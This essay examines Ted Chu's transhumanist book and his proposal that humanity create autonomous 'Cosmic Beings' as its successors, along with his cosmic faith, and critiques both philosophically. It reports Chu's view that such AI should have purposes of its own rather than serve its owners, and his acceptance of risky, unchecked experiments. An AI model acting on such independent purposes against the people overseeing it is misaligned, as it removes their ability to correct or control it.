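# Ted Chu's critique of human-centered values and his call for a cosmic faith

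## Ted Chu, his book and the Cosmic Being

Ted Chu is an economist who argued, in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), that the human species is one stage in a longer evolution and that its purpose is to create the intelligent beings who will come after it. He calls such a being a Cosmic Being, or CoBe. His argument belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Many transhumanists tend to want technology to make human lives longer, healthier and happier, but Chu wants it to help life and intelligence spread through the universe, which he thinks human beings as they now are cannot achieve. The book and a handful of related talks, interviews and essays all date from 2014, so his remarks about intelligent machines predate the AI systems of the 2020s.

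Chu grew up in a poor family in China, took a degree in economic management at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1986 and finished a doctorate in economics at Georgetown University in 1991. After some years in consulting and a short spell at the World Bank, he joined General Motors in 1996. The biography on the page for Danaylov's podcast interview, *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (2014), calls him a former chief economist of the company. That title is uncertain, because a speaker's biography for his 2010 talk *China in the Global Economy* lists him as senior manager of economic and industry analysis, and the Korea Economic Institute of America's *G. Mustafa Mohatarem* names Mohatarem as General Motors' chief economist from 1995 to 2018. Chu then became chief economist of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a very large state investment fund, and by 2014 he was teaching economics at New York University's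 Abu Dhabi campus. His second career, in philosophy, grew out of an existential crisis at the age of 29, as he told Danaylov. He survived the attacks of 11 September 2001 but lost his book manuscript in them. He also founded the CoBe Institute, a nonprofit in Michigan. According to the World Bank's *Ted Chu*, he became chief economist of the International Finance Corporation in September 2014, and the Millennium Institute's *Ted Chu* now lists him as its chief economic adviser.

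The book is 486 pages long. Foreword Reviews' *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, the listing for a gold award in philosophy, gives its subject as "what humanity is for". Chu's answer is that humanity is both an end and a means, but the publisher's advertising tends to leave out the first part. The blurb suggests that the human race may be a means "rather than an end". Chu's own sentence, as quoted in 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014), is that "humanity is also a means to a greater end", where "also" implies that it is an end too. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman reads the book the same way in *Book review* (2014), saying that Chu sees humankind as an end in itself and also as a means to a higher evolutionary end.

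Giulio Prisco, reviewing the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, remarks in IEET (2014) that Chu spends little time on current results in AI, robotics or synthetic biology and takes the technical feasibility of the successors he envisions for humanity as given. Chu does offer one quick argument for it. Natural evolution, which has no mind, produced the extraordinarily intricate living cell and conscious minds, including Einstein's, so he reasons that deliberate work in a laboratory should be able to do at least as much. He thinks people lack a reason to try. He proposes to supply one with the Cosmic View, an outlook that judges human purpose by humanity's place in the whole history of the universe and that he wants people to hold as a faith.

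### From natural selection to conscious evolution

Chu's history starts with single-celled organisms more than three billion years ago and runs to a civilization that sends spacecraft out of the solar system. He gave the clearest outline of it in an emailed interview with the Brazilian magazine IHU On-Line, published in Portuguese as *A fabricação de uma nova humanidade* (Junges and Gallas, 2014). For nearly all of that history, natural selection drove evolution. Organisms varied, the variants competed, and most failed. In the book, as quoted by IEET, Chu describes this process as one of "exuberant creation and ruthless elimination".

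With *Homo sapiens*, which Chu dates to about 150,000 years ago, minds began to direct some of the change. He calls this conscious evolution and counts all of human culture as its first phase. Culture works far faster than natural selection because people can copy a better plough or a better law within a generation, without waiting for genes to spread. Chu cites the last 10,000 years as proof of how much difference this made. But human nature constrains culture, and culture cannot remove that constraint.

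His example in the interview comes from economics, his own field. He told Junges and Gallas that people have moral instincts but their selfish motives go deeper, so a market economy serves the public only under firm rules. Too many rules kill initiative, while too few let some capitalists gain unfairly at everyone else's expense. Chu thinks regulated capitalism has worked better than anything else so far. Societies can move back and forth between the two failures, but he expects none to escape the trade-off while its members remain human, because cultural changes to the rules don't change human nature.

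The second phase begins when people can change that creature. Chu calls it "conscious evolution 2.0" and names three routes to it: improving the human genome, building intelligent and conscious robots, and merging people with hardware and software into autonomous cyborgs. He does not choose among them, and compares them to the many kinds of body that arose in natural evolution before more sophisticated species appeared. In the market example, enhanced humans or self-aware robots might have stronger altruistic motives, and the rules around them could then be looser. They would also want different things. Chu observes that nearly everybody who gets richer eats more meat, and that nearly everybody would like a house by a warm sea. He bets that most of the new beings would have no use for meat, so much farmland could go back to nature.

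Chu also has an economist's reason for thinking the second phase is due. "Human beings are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth," he told Danaylov, as quoted by 33rd Square. Industry has learned to improve nearly everything it uses except the people. He disagrees with the futurist Alvin Toffler, who described information technology as a third wave of civilization after agriculture and industry. Chu reads the economic indicators as showing that computers gave the industrial revolution a few more decades of growth but started nothing on the scale of the first two waves. 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014) reports a talk in which he said the real third wave would be posthuman, meaning it would belong to beings no longer bound by human biology.

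He knew that most people saw no such bottleneck and believed that human creativity has no limit and that growth still depends wholly on humans, with intelligent machines as their servants. Chu granted Junges and Gallas that things look that way, but compared the situation to the Malthusian trap. Before industry, population could grow exponentially while food production grew only linearly, and war, famine and disease cut the population back. He says people recognised this as a limit of the agrarian age only once industrial technology had given them a way past it. He expects the limits of human nature to become obvious in the same way, after enhanced humans or superintelligent robots exist. The comparison explains how a limit could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that human creativity has one.

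In Chu's "conscious evolution", people would pick the direction and set up trials rather than work from a blueprint, and much of the rest would come from variation and failure. The best way to make new life forms and new intelligence, he writes in a passage that IEET reproduces, is "to allow them to emerge through evolution, as nature does", only much faster and with more variety. Chu calls this attitude "extreme nature-worshipping". He is also glad that no world government is in sight, because a single authority could shut down the experiments, and he wants room left for zealots and cranks who will keep going after repeated failure.

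### What makes a being a Cosmic Being

The book, as quoted by IEET, defines a CoBe as an "autonomous intelligent cosmic being" that adapts spontaneously and has "a will to continuously evolve" and to carry the frontier of evolution further into the universe. Such a being acts on its own account and adjusts to new surroundings without waiting for a designer to rebuild it. The will to keep evolving rules out even a brilliant being that reaches a comfortable state and stops there. Because the frontier lies in the universe at large, a CoBe must also be able to live away from Earth, and Chu thinks the human body fails this requirement. He told Junges and Gallas that people have reached the Moon and may reach Mars, but that cost and capability stand in the way of sending them into deep space, since natural selection fitted them to one planet rather than the extremes of the cosmos.

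The definition leaves out what a CoBe is made of. According to 33rd Square, Chu said in his talk, "Call them transhumans or cyborgs," before explaining that he preferred his own word. So a CoBe is defined by what it can do and what it wants, and could in principle start from a human body, a machine or a mixture.

An enhanced human therefore need not be a CoBe. Someone with edited genes, a sharper memory and a lifespan of two centuries would belong to the second phase of conscious evolution, and Chu would welcome such people. But if they still needed air, warmth and gravity, and mainly wanted to enjoy their long lives, they would lack two things a CoBe needs, the ability to live beyond Earth and the will to keep evolving. Chu speaks of a new species that will succeed ours. In his review for IEET, Prisco objects that Chu separates humanity from posthumanity too sharply. He would rather picture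 humans and machines blending until nobody could tell which was which.

A CoBe differs from an AI tool in having purposes of its own, including the purpose of continuing to evolve. A machine could outdo people at every intellectual task and still do only what its owners ask. It would then be a servant, the word Chu used with Junges and Gallas, and greater skill alone would not make it a successor. Chu's hopes for AI therefore depend on it having its own purposes, which most engineers would not list as a requirement for a useful product.

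The CoBe also has an ancestor in the Overhuman of the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. The prophet of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* teaches that humankind is something to overcome, a tightrope over an abyss between the ape and the Overhuman. Chu borrows so much from this idea that Zimmerman suggests he could have subtitled his book "Nietzsche 2.0". But Nietzsche's Overhuman was to keep the human body and raise it to something higher, while Chu expects the CoBe to do without the limits of an organic body altogether. He regards that body as fragile, and as the source of the craving and aggression behind much human suffering. Zarathustra also tells his listeners to stay "faithful to the Earth", whereas Chu asks for loyalty to cosmic creativity, the process that produced the Earth and its inhabitants and will, he thinks, continue beyond them.

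Zimmerman adds that Nietzsche scholars would say Chu gives too much weight to the prologue, where the tightrope appears, because Zarathustra later changes his account of the Overhuman. Zimmerman does not think this weakens Chu's argument much. Chu writes about the CoBe far more often than the Overhuman, which Zimmerman takes as a sign that the Overhuman inspires Chu but is not his literal goal.

### Why Chu distrusts the word "Singularity"

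In 2014 most people who discussed machines overtaking humans talked about the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had given the idea its best-known form in a 1993 essay. In its abstract, reproduced in organism.earth's *Transhumanism*, he predicted that people would be able to build superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Chu agreed that the human era was ending, but he mentions the Singularity only in passing in his book. Chu (2014) gave his reasons in *What Is the Singularity?*.

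Predictions of when the Singularity will arrive depend on what the word means. For Vinge, it is the time when people will understand the new reality about as well as a goldfish understands modern civilization. He expected this before 2030, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045. Chu, writing in 2014, did not believe that anything like Vinge's description was near. He argues that people already live comfortably with things they do not understand, such as the inside of a smartphone, by using metaphors to relate them to familiar things. He also invokes the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they command. A Type I civilization has mastered the energy of its planet, and a Type III civilization that of a galaxy. Chu thought that, with luck and effort, humanity might reach Type I in 100 to 200 years. He reasons that if someone today can describe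 nuclear power to hunter-gatherers, advanced transhumans should be able to describe a Type I civilization to us.

Other people use the word "Singularity" more loosely, for accelerating technology and an explosion of intelligence. Chu replies that the Singularity in this sense is nothing new, because evolution has been speeding up from the beginning, first in nature and then in culture. The word frightens people, and he hopes to reassure them by showing that the process has a long history. This conflicts slightly with his claim elsewhere that the most astonishing development is still to come. Presumably he means that this long-running acceleration will produce new beings, but readers who fear those beings may not find the age of the process very comforting.

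Chu also dislikes the smooth curve that usually illustrates the idea. "When you look at evolutionary history, nothing is so smooth," he says in 33rd Square's report. In a passage from the book quoted by IEET, he is wary of talk about "smooth sailing to the inevitable Singularity" and expects conscious evolution to bring calamities as well as advances. According to Zimmerman, Chu concedes that humankind may be unable to create CoBe even if it makes this a major goal.

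Chu's deepest complaint is that the Singularity gives people no goal. "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important," he writes. The Singularity is a forecast about technology, and a person could accept the forecast without learning whether to help, resist or stand aside. In Chu's view, secular thinkers have replaced religious purpose with human well-being, a goal he rejects, and the Singularity offers no replacement.

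The same essay contains his most concrete picture of life after humans, which comes from the book's twelfth chapter. In it, CoBe have reached Type III and can use the energy of a whole galaxy. They might travel very fast, perhaps even faster than light. But unless they also find a way to communicate instantly, such as through wormholes, distance will cut them off from one another, and each group will know the others' history but never their present. Chu compares this to a return to tribal life, with every "tribe" of CoBe learning and evolving separately, and calls it a Second Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers used "Axial Age" for the period between about 800 and 200 BC, when many of the great spiritual traditions arose in societies that had little contact with each other. At the speed of light, a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, which is two-thirds of the time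 Chu allows for the whole existence of *Homo sapiens*. Beings with a will to keep evolving could change a great deal while they waited for a reply.

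## Why Chu rejects human happiness as the final goal

Chu wants people to be happy, free, peaceful and prosperous, but he values these things for the sake of something larger. In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2021) quotes a passage from Chu's book in which Chu calls the goal of maximizing human happiness "egocentric complacency" at best and "decadent self-indulgence" at worst. Chu complains that people who pursue this goal assume humankind is an end in itself.

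That is hard to reconcile with his view that humanity is both an end and a means. The likeliest explanation is that Chu values human beings in their own right but ranks them below creation as a whole. In another passage that Blackford quotes, Chu writes, "The absolute end is the entire Cosmic Creation", which for him includes whatever comes after humanity. The ranking matters only when goals conflict. If a rich society had to choose between improving its members' lives further and working on CoBe, by that ranking it should choose CoBe.

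### The argument from cosmic growth

Chu gave the reasoning in its shortest form to Junges and Gallas. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Over more than three billion years, life on Earth has grown from single cells into a civilization that can send spacecraft out of the solar system.
2. Human beings are the only species on Earth that knows this has happened.
3. If humanity has a purpose beyond its own existence, that purpose is to extend this growth through the whole universe.
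4. Human bodies and minds cannot do so.
5. Therefore human beings should create beings who can, and human happiness ranks below this duty.

Chu grants in the interview that people can debate whether humanity has any purpose beyond itself, hence the "if". In his next answer he drops the "if" and calls filling the universe with life and intelligence humanity's mission. To do so, he needs to show that humanity has such a purpose and that it should outrank the purposes people already have, but he argues for neither in the interview. Blackford finds a similar inconsistency in the book. Sometimes Chu writes as if a cosmic purpose binds people whether they like it or not, and sometimes he follows Nietzsche and invites humanity to set itself a goal. People don't need three billion years of history to justify a goal they choose for themselves, although it may inspire them, and that history is far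 from enough to justify an obligation they never chose.

Chu's claim that only humans know about the growth of life is meant to explain why the job of furthering it falls to them. But being the only witness creates a duty only when something is at stake. A walker who alone sees a child drowning in a pond must act because drowning is terrible, but one who alone notices the pond slowly spreading across a field has no duty to help it spread. Chu also rightly limits the claim to Earth. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) thinks it unlikely that humans are the only technological beings in the universe. If so, the future of cosmic life does not depend on humanity alone.

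The limits of the human body also do not show by themselves that CoBe is needed. Even if people can never live far from the Sun, they could still send out hardy microbes, or machines that built habitats and took orders from home. Life, and perhaps a kind of intelligence, would then spread without any being that had purposes of its own. Chu needs the further claim that only independent minds could adapt to what they found. That is plausible for places where an order from Earth takes thousands of years to arrive, but he has to defend it separately, as a claim about engineering and distance.

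Zimmerman reports another argument from the book that depends less on the history. A meteor could wipe out self-conscious life on Earth, and if such life is rare, its loss would be a tragedy for the whole cosmos. So staying as we are is not safe. This is a good reason to protect the planet and eventually settle beyond it. But a meteor would also end human happiness, so someone who cares only about happiness can accept the argument too, and it doesn't support ranking happiness second.

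### Chu's case against maximizing happiness

In his essay on the Singularity, Chu also asserts that maximizing human happiness is "not only unattainable" but contrary to the "will" of the universe, which is for humanity to complete its transitory role. He refers readers to the book's eighth chapter for the argument.

One reason to think human happiness is an unattainable goal is that people get used to good fortune, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. A rise in income or comfort pleases people for a while, and then they want more. But if a goal is bad because nobody can ever complete it, the same objection applies to Chu's own goal of filling the entire universe with life and intelligence. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, most visible galaxies are already out of reach of anything leaving Earth today, even at the speed of light. Chu also admits that people may fail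 to create CoBe at all. He could reply that partial success counts, and that a thousand living planets are better than one. That seems right, but partial progress toward happiness counts too. Fewer children die of malaria than once did, and that matters even if their parents are never perfectly happy.

The comparison could still favour Chu if efforts to increase happiness left people no happier than before, while efforts towards CoBe added up over time. He would need evidence that nothing people do for one another has a lasting effect on how well their lives go, which is very hard to believe. He also recommends the cosmic goal partly for its rewards. He told Junges and Gallas that it would be nobler and more gratifying than human happiness, and that posthumans would enjoy pleasures people cannot even dream of. These claims may only be meant to persuade, but they appeal to the desire for happiness,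 which he ranks second to the cosmic goal.

The "will" of the universe cannot be literal, because Chu does not believe in a God with wishes. His God, in a phrase Blackford quotes, is an "ongoing, impersonal, but coherent cosmic process". He does not believe in fate either, and he warns against any feeling of preordained destiny because, according to Zimmerman, twentieth-century totalitarian movements used such talk to justify terrible deeds. So "will" has to mean something like a tendency. People can act against a tendency, as they do when they build a dam, and doing so is not wrong in itself.

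Chu's next argument is about character. In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche's prophet warns a crowd about the "last man", who has his small comforts and no longer longs for anything beyond himself. The crowd shouts back that it wants to be the last man. According to Zimmerman, Chu thinks modern societies have made much the same choice by concentrating on utility maximization, the economists' term for giving people as much as possible of what they want. The picture is striking, but people can refuse to be the last man without trying to create humanity's successors. They can compose music, prove theorems or fight an injustice, which are all part of human flourishing. The argument therefore counts against settling for comfort but leaves most human-centered ethics intact. Zimmerman also points out that Chu relies too heavily on this prologue, so Nietzsche supports Chu's case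 less than the scene suggests.

Finally, Chu argues on economic grounds that human beings are becoming a bottleneck to growth. 33rd Square quotes him as saying that in developing human resources "we are still at a hunter-gatherer stage". He told Junges and Gallas that this limit is common to the energy, economic and environmental crises, and that it hinders solutions to problems such as ageing populations. This is the reason for his posthuman third wave, in which the next great gain has to come from changing the worker. In the 2014 lecture that 33rd Square reports, he added that a booming economy had given people no incentive to look for a new goal, but that the fear of becoming obsolete might now give them one.

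Even if Chu is right about the bottleneck, that has little bearing on whether happiness should be the final goal. Economists usually care about growth because of what it lets people have and do. On that view, removing the human bottleneck is good only if it leaves people better off, so happiness, or something close to it, is still the final goal. If Chu instead holds that growth matters even when no human benefits, he has assumed the conclusion he wanted the economics to support.

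### Whether evolution has a direction

Much therefore rests on the claim that evolution is heading somewhere. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist, has tried to put a number on the growth of complexity over the history of the universe. His measure is energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system each second for each gram of its mass. In symbols it is

Φ = P / m

where P is the energy flow in ergs per second (an erg is a very small unit of energy) and m is the mass in grams. The Sun's figure follows from the values in *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015). It gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so each gram accounts for only 2 ergs per second. The Sun is bright because it is enormous. A worm, according to the column Science Musings (2002), manages roughly 10,000 ergs per second per gram, or 5,000 times as much.

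When Chaisson orders systems by age, the figures tend to rise from stars to living things to human societies. The highest figure in the same column is 10 billion, for a Pentium computer chip. An admirer of Chu could take this as good news, since the trend seems to continue past human beings to machines.

Chaisson's measure, free energy rate density, has several problems. An adult at rest uses about 80 watts, or a little over 11,000 ergs per second per gram, so a person scores about the same as the worm. A mouse scores several times higher than either, because small mammals burn energy faster for their weight. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, points out that many of Chaisson's figures count all the energy that flows through a system, including the energy it wastes, so an efficient system can rank as less complex than a wasteful one. Solis adds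 that Chaisson does not check his ranking against other measures of complexity, of which one physicist has collected more than forty. Solis also denies that a computer chip is a complex system in the usual sense, because it does not organize itself. Excluding chips removes the top of the curve, which is the part most useful to Chu.

Chaisson himself does not think the trend has a direction. He writes that complexity has grown "unceasingly, uncaringly, and unpredictably" along an aimless path, and that the data contain no sign of a purpose or a plan. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how such a trend can arise without anything driving life toward complexity. Life began about as simple as life can be, so random change could extend its range only toward greater complexity. Some lineages became more complex, others became simpler, and most organisms stayed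 microbes, but the most complex creature alive at any time tended to be more complex than any before it.

Chu can accept all of this and still say, correctly, that life and intelligence have grown. Chaisson also agrees with him that humans are not the summit of the process. But Chu can no longer claim that humanity would be getting in the way of something if it stayed as it is.

### Whether a direction creates a duty

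Even if evolution has a direction, Chu's argument is open to a complaint David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume remarked that writers on morality often move without warning from what is the case to what ought to be, and he wanted them to give a reason for the change. Philosophers call the missing step the is-ought gap, because facts alone do not supply it. Chu starts with facts about single cells, spacecraft and the human body, and ends with conclusions about what people should do.

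G. E. Moore raised a related objection to evolutionary ethics in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Herbert Spencer had treated more evolved conduct as better conduct. Moore replied that a person can agree that some conduct is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "more evolved" meant "good", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Philosophers still argue about how much this proves about the nature of goodness, but the objection to Chu requires only that the question be a real one. Someone could be certain that CoBe were the next stage of evolution and still wonder whether their arrival would be good.

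The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, went further in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He thought ethical progress depended on fighting the "cosmic process", which among living things meant the struggle for existence. Evolution produced human kindness and cruelty by the same means, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". The struggle also doesn't reliably favour anything people would call higher. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, Huxley said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae.

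Chu hopes the new beings will be more altruistic than people, so he is choosing which parts of the cosmic process to continue. He wants to keep its creativity and reduce its selfishness. He could have picked other trends. Chaisson points out that order grows only in small islands, while disorder increases faster around them, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. Yet nobody concludes that people have a duty to increase disorder. Chu prefers the growth of order because he thinks life and intelligence are good, and he had to hold that view before he could decide which trend deserved his loyalty.

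Chu answers this kind of objection by pointing to the book's fourth chapter, where he says he argued at length that "science is not value-free". This is surely true of how scientists work. They choose what to study, how much evidence is enough and which risks to accept, and they prize honesty. But the values that guide an investigation are not conclusions of it, so his reply leaves the gap between facts and values open. A researcher may study lung cancer because she wants people to live longer, but her finding that smoking causes it gives a smoker a reason to quit only if the smoker also cares about living longer, or about something else that cancer would take away. Similarly, science can show how to promote the growth of life, but a person who does not already value that growth can accept every finding and remain unmoved.

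Chu also told Junges and Gallas that humanity and the universe are one, so the final goal is to "be one with the universe". This doesn't fill the gap in his argument either. If people are already one with the universe, they remain so whatever they do, and the last man living in comfort is as much a part of it as a CoBe travelling across the galaxy.

Blackford asks why anyone should adopt goals like Chu's unless those goals serve, at least indirectly, values the person already has. Human laws do not impose them, few people desire them, and an impersonal process cannot give orders. He suspects that the idea of a goal that binds people regardless of what they care about is incoherent. Not all philosophers would go that far. Tim Mulgan, for instance, argues in *Purpose in the Universe* that the universe has a purpose in which human beings are not central, and he defends that view against the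 charge that it leaves no room for human well-being. A reader who believes in a cosmic purpose therefore still has to work out what it implies for human happiness.

Chu could repair his argument by stating openly that the growth of life and intelligence is good in itself. Many people would agree, at least in thinking that a living universe is better than a dead one. Adding this missing value would close the gap in his argument, but the three billion years of history would then add little support, since growth would be just as good if it had started recently. People who accept this value also usually hold others. To put happiness second, Chu would have to show that growth is more important, and he cannot establish that by studying evolution.

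### What Chaisson takes from the same history

Chaisson reveres the history of the universe as much as Chu does. In *Our Cosmic Heritage*, an essay based on two talks he gave in 1986, he calls cosmic evolution his religion and the process of change his God. He divides the past into an era when energy dominated and an era when matter did, and he expects a Life Era in which technological beings control matter. He observed, as Chu would later, that people were on the verge of altering their own genes and were "forcing a change in the way things change".

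From this he draws an ethics of survival. He argues that people should think of themselves first as citizens of a planet and aim for what is best for all humankind. He proposes a "principle of cosmic selection", under which technological civilizations survive only if they develop a global ethics in time. Although he considers change sacred, his practical goal is to keep the human species going. Chu thinks the cosmic story has made this kind of human-centered ethics obsolete.

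Hume's objection is less of a problem for Chaisson, at least when he is careful. He mostly advises that our species must learn to act as one if it is to survive. Most people already want it to survive, so he doesn't need to derive that value from facts. When he writes that cosmic evolution "mandates" a global ethics, he makes the same leap from facts to values as Chu, because cosmic evolution would continue without us. Chu and Chaisson look at the same history with the same awe but arrive at different final goals, so the history alone can't have determined either man's choice.

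According to Zimmerman, Chu also concedes that supporters of transhumanism may be wrong to think that CoBe would continue cosmic evolution. This may be his most damaging concession, because continuing cosmic evolution was the reason for ranking happiness below the creation of CoBe. If the new beings settled into comfort or destroyed one another, people would have given up some of their well-being without advancing anything Chu counts as an ultimate end. Spending the same effort on curing a disease avoids this risk, since the patients are better off whatever turns out to be true about the cosmos.

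## The faith Chu wants in place of traditional religion

Chu tries to win people over with a new version of religion as well as the history of evolution. He proposed it in his 2014 talk, 33rd Square reports, because he finds fault with both the old religions and the secular outlook that replaced them.

In his essay on the Singularity, Chu writes that modern science has made literal readings of scripture untenable. He also faults the secular world for keeping only human well-being as a goal and throwing out "the ancient wisdom of transcendental faith," meaning devotion to something greater than human beings.

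The first half of the complaint applies to fewer believers than it may seem. Geology and biology rule out a six-day creation a few thousand years ago, but Augustine argued in the fifth century that the days of Genesis were not ordinary days, and many Jews and Christians agree with him. Chu's real disagreement with these believers is about God. As Zimmerman explains, the biblical tradition regards God as an eternal and unchanging creator, whereas Chu takes God to be a creative principle at work in cosmic evolution. Science can't settle that question, because an unchanging God could have created an evolving universe.

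### What Chu takes from the Bible and from China

IEET quotes Chu as saying that the Cosmic View combines "the Western transcendent faith in Cosmic Creation" with "the Eastern realistic view of humanity". The Western part draws on Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. According to Zimmerman, Chu reads this as a call for them to become creators too. They would honour God by making new things, including minds free of the limits of human genes. Chu isn't troubled that this might seem to require divine powers. He told Junges and Gallas that what people consider divine changes over time. Early tribal peoples would have seen flying between continents as a divine power, while people today might reserve the word for using all the energy of the Sun.

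In Zimmerman's account, Chu suggests that the traditional Chinese awareness of human limits should always temper the yearning to transcend them. This realism also supports Chu's case, since someone who doubts that people can ever be perfect has more reason to look beyond humanity.

Zimmerman adds that one can read both Taoism and biblical monotheism as supporting the creation of CoBe. The Tao, the way of nature that gives no orders, resembles Chu's impersonal God. But the reading has to be selective. Chapter 80 of the *Tao Te Ching* praises a small country whose people leave their labour-saving tools unused, enjoy their plain food and grow old without visiting the next village, though they can hear its dogs bark. Such people would be unlikely to found a galactic civilization, and they look much like the "last man" whom Chu despises.

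### What a believer would believe

Believers in the Cosmic View would revere nature by studying how it creates and then creating in the same way, so a biologist who builds a new kind of cell would be doing something close to worship. This is the religious side of Chu's "extreme nature-worshipping". In the book, as IEET quotes it, he says people need to understand nature's workings "to the point of profound reverence", and that Darwin's theory matters less for showing that humans descended from lower species than for showing that "we can continue to evolve".

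The publisher's blurb calls the duty to serve cosmic evolution a "new divine covenant". In the Bible, a covenant usually binds both sides. Abraham's descendants owe God obedience, and God promises them land and protection. Chu's God is a process and cannot promise anything, so this covenant binds only humans.

Chu's faith offers no afterlife either. His remedy for the fear of death is to make one's interests wider and more impersonal until "the spiritual walls of the self recede" and one's life merges into the whole. This follows, almost word for word, a passage in *How to Grow Old* by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had no religious faith. The advice is good, and a grandmother who cares more about her grandchildren's future than her own may already be following it. But if it worked for Russell, it doesn't depend on CoBe or on a creative principle in the universe, so it gives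 people little reason to choose Chu's faith.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit palaeontologist whom Chu cites in the book, had earlier made a similar diagnosis. According to the Center for Christogenesis' *The Death of God and the Rebirth of God*, he thought the God of the Gospel had to become the God of Evolution, because people were searching for a God "proportionate to the new dimensions of a universe" that science had revealed. He held that consciousness grows as matter becomes more complex, and he expected evolution to end in a godlike state he called the Omega Point. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, writes that Teilhard welcomed genetic engineering and computers and believed Christ was at work in both evolution and technology.

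Chu's faith differs from Teilhard's most in what it offers the believer. Teilhard thought that evolution converges on a final unity and that everyone had a right to enter the kingdom of heaven. Chu thinks evolution has no final state and may scatter CoBe into isolated "tribes". Teilhard called humanity "the arrow pointing the way" to the unification of the world, while Chu regards it as a stage that evolution will pass. Teilhard can therefore promise people a share in that final unity, but his promise depends on Christian beliefs that Chu has given up.

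### A heroic faith

"Heroic" is a good description of what Chu asks of people, though it doesn't seem to be his own word. He doesn't use it in his essay on the Singularity or in his interview with Junges and Gallas, and his reviewers don't quote him using it. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) repeat a classification in which "heroic or Nietzschean ethics" characterizes one strand of transhumanism. Chu is close to that strand because he draws on Nietzsche.

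Chu's faith means accepting danger and loss for a goal one will not live to enjoy. Zimmerman says that Chu calls for the courage to attempt something extraordinary despite significant risks, and that the upheaval might be worse than the one the Industrial Revolution caused. A person could spend a whole career on CoBe and die before anything came of it. Chu offers no afterlife to make up for this, so he asks more of believers than a religion that promises its martyrs heaven. They would also be working for another kind of being, whereas Moses, who died within sight of the promised land, had led his own people there.

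Chu makes the faith sound easier when he addresses the general public. He told Junges and Gallas that conscious evolution would be an exciting adventure that benefits everybody, which would leave much less need for sacrifice. Both descriptions could be true for people who find the work rewarding in itself, as mountaineers do with climbing even though they know it may kill them, but most people don't want to risk their lives for that kind of reward.

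Chu thinks argument will not be enough, most likely because the sacrifices would come now and the benefits much later. An argument might convince people that CoBe would be a good thing without moving them to act. He opens his book by asking what it would take for humanity to accept its new place and purpose, and part of his answer is that religious feeling is "too great a natural creative motivation to ignore". He writes that faith stretches the soul "like a powerfully drawn bow" and lets people aim at the furthest goals. The image closely resembles one in the preface to Nietzsche's *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), though Nietzsche wrote that the struggle against Christianity, rather than faith, had drawn the bow.

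Faith would also supply the value missing from Chu's evolutionary argument, that the growth of life is good. But this won't persuade a sceptic, who lacks the faith and has no reason to acquire it except that it would help a project he doesn't share. Chu's remark that faith is something to "take advantage of" adds to the difficulty, since people can rarely make themselves believe something just because the belief would make them work harder.

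### Whether an impersonal faith can move people

In his review for IEET, Prisco, who shares Chu's cosmic goal, finds the Cosmic View intellectually satisfying but doubts that it will move most people. He fears that it is too impersonal, especially for Westerners, whose outlook centres on the self. Chu recognises this problem in the book, admitting that Deism, the belief in a creator who does not intervene in the world, never took root among most Americans even though leaders of their Revolution held it. He proposes blending the impersonal God with "certain human-friendly characteristics", much as astronomers add colour to pictures from space telescopes.

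The comparison suggests a limit on what Chu can add. Colours in a telescope picture often stand for something real, such as light from a particular gas, so they help people see what is there. Chu could likewise add songs, festivals and stories about great scientists. If he added a God who listens to prayers, he would be adding something he thinks does not exist, though the comfort of such a God is a large part of what draws people to religion.

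Songs and festivals alone have a poor record of attracting followers. In the mid-nineteenth century the French philosopher Auguste Comte founded a Religion of Humanity, with priests, sacraments and a calendar whose months honoured figures such as Moses and Homer. It attracted only small congregations, even though humanity is a much more familiar object of worship than Chu's. Prisco concludes that Chu addresses the problem of emotional appeal without solving it. He hopes others will solve it, and thinks people would find a future of evolved humans more appealing.

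Other faiths without a personal God have moved millions of people, though. Nationalists and communists have died for the nation or the classless society with no promise of heaven. Their devotion to an impersonal cause should encourage Chu, but many of them also killed for their cause.

### Zealots without a destiny

Chu warns against talk of destiny because of how totalitarian movements used it. Yet in a passage IEET reproduces, he accepts "the risk of serious damage" and writes that "we badly need single-minded religious zealots, political fanatics, and scientific cranks".

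These views might fit together as mutation and natural selection do. A mutation does not correct itself, but selection removes it if it fails. Chu's zealots would likewise cling to their projects while society as a whole practised what he calls "negative pragmatism", which means finding what does not work and getting rid of it. The zealots would not have to be wise, as long as none of them could stop the others. A world government would weaken this safeguard, because a single group of fanatics might take control of the government.

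The arrangement works only while failures stay small enough for other people to survive them and learn. Someone who wastes his own savings on a machine that will never work does little harm. But the totalitarian movements Chu has in mind did their worst harm through national governments, so the lack of a world government was no protection. Chu himself says Mao's slogan "Let a hundred flowers bloom" reflects the true spirit of evolution. After Mao used it to invite open criticism, his government turned on the critics in 1957 and branded more than half a million people as rightists.

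Experiments with new minds could be even harder to contain. Some of Chu's critics would apply the precautionary principle and forbid work on CoBe until someone had dealt with its dangers. According to Zimmerman, Chu replies that the same rule would have blocked many of the best technologies of the past 150 years. He may well be right, but people could usually repair or abandon a technology that went wrong, and they may not be able to do this with beings more capable than themselves.

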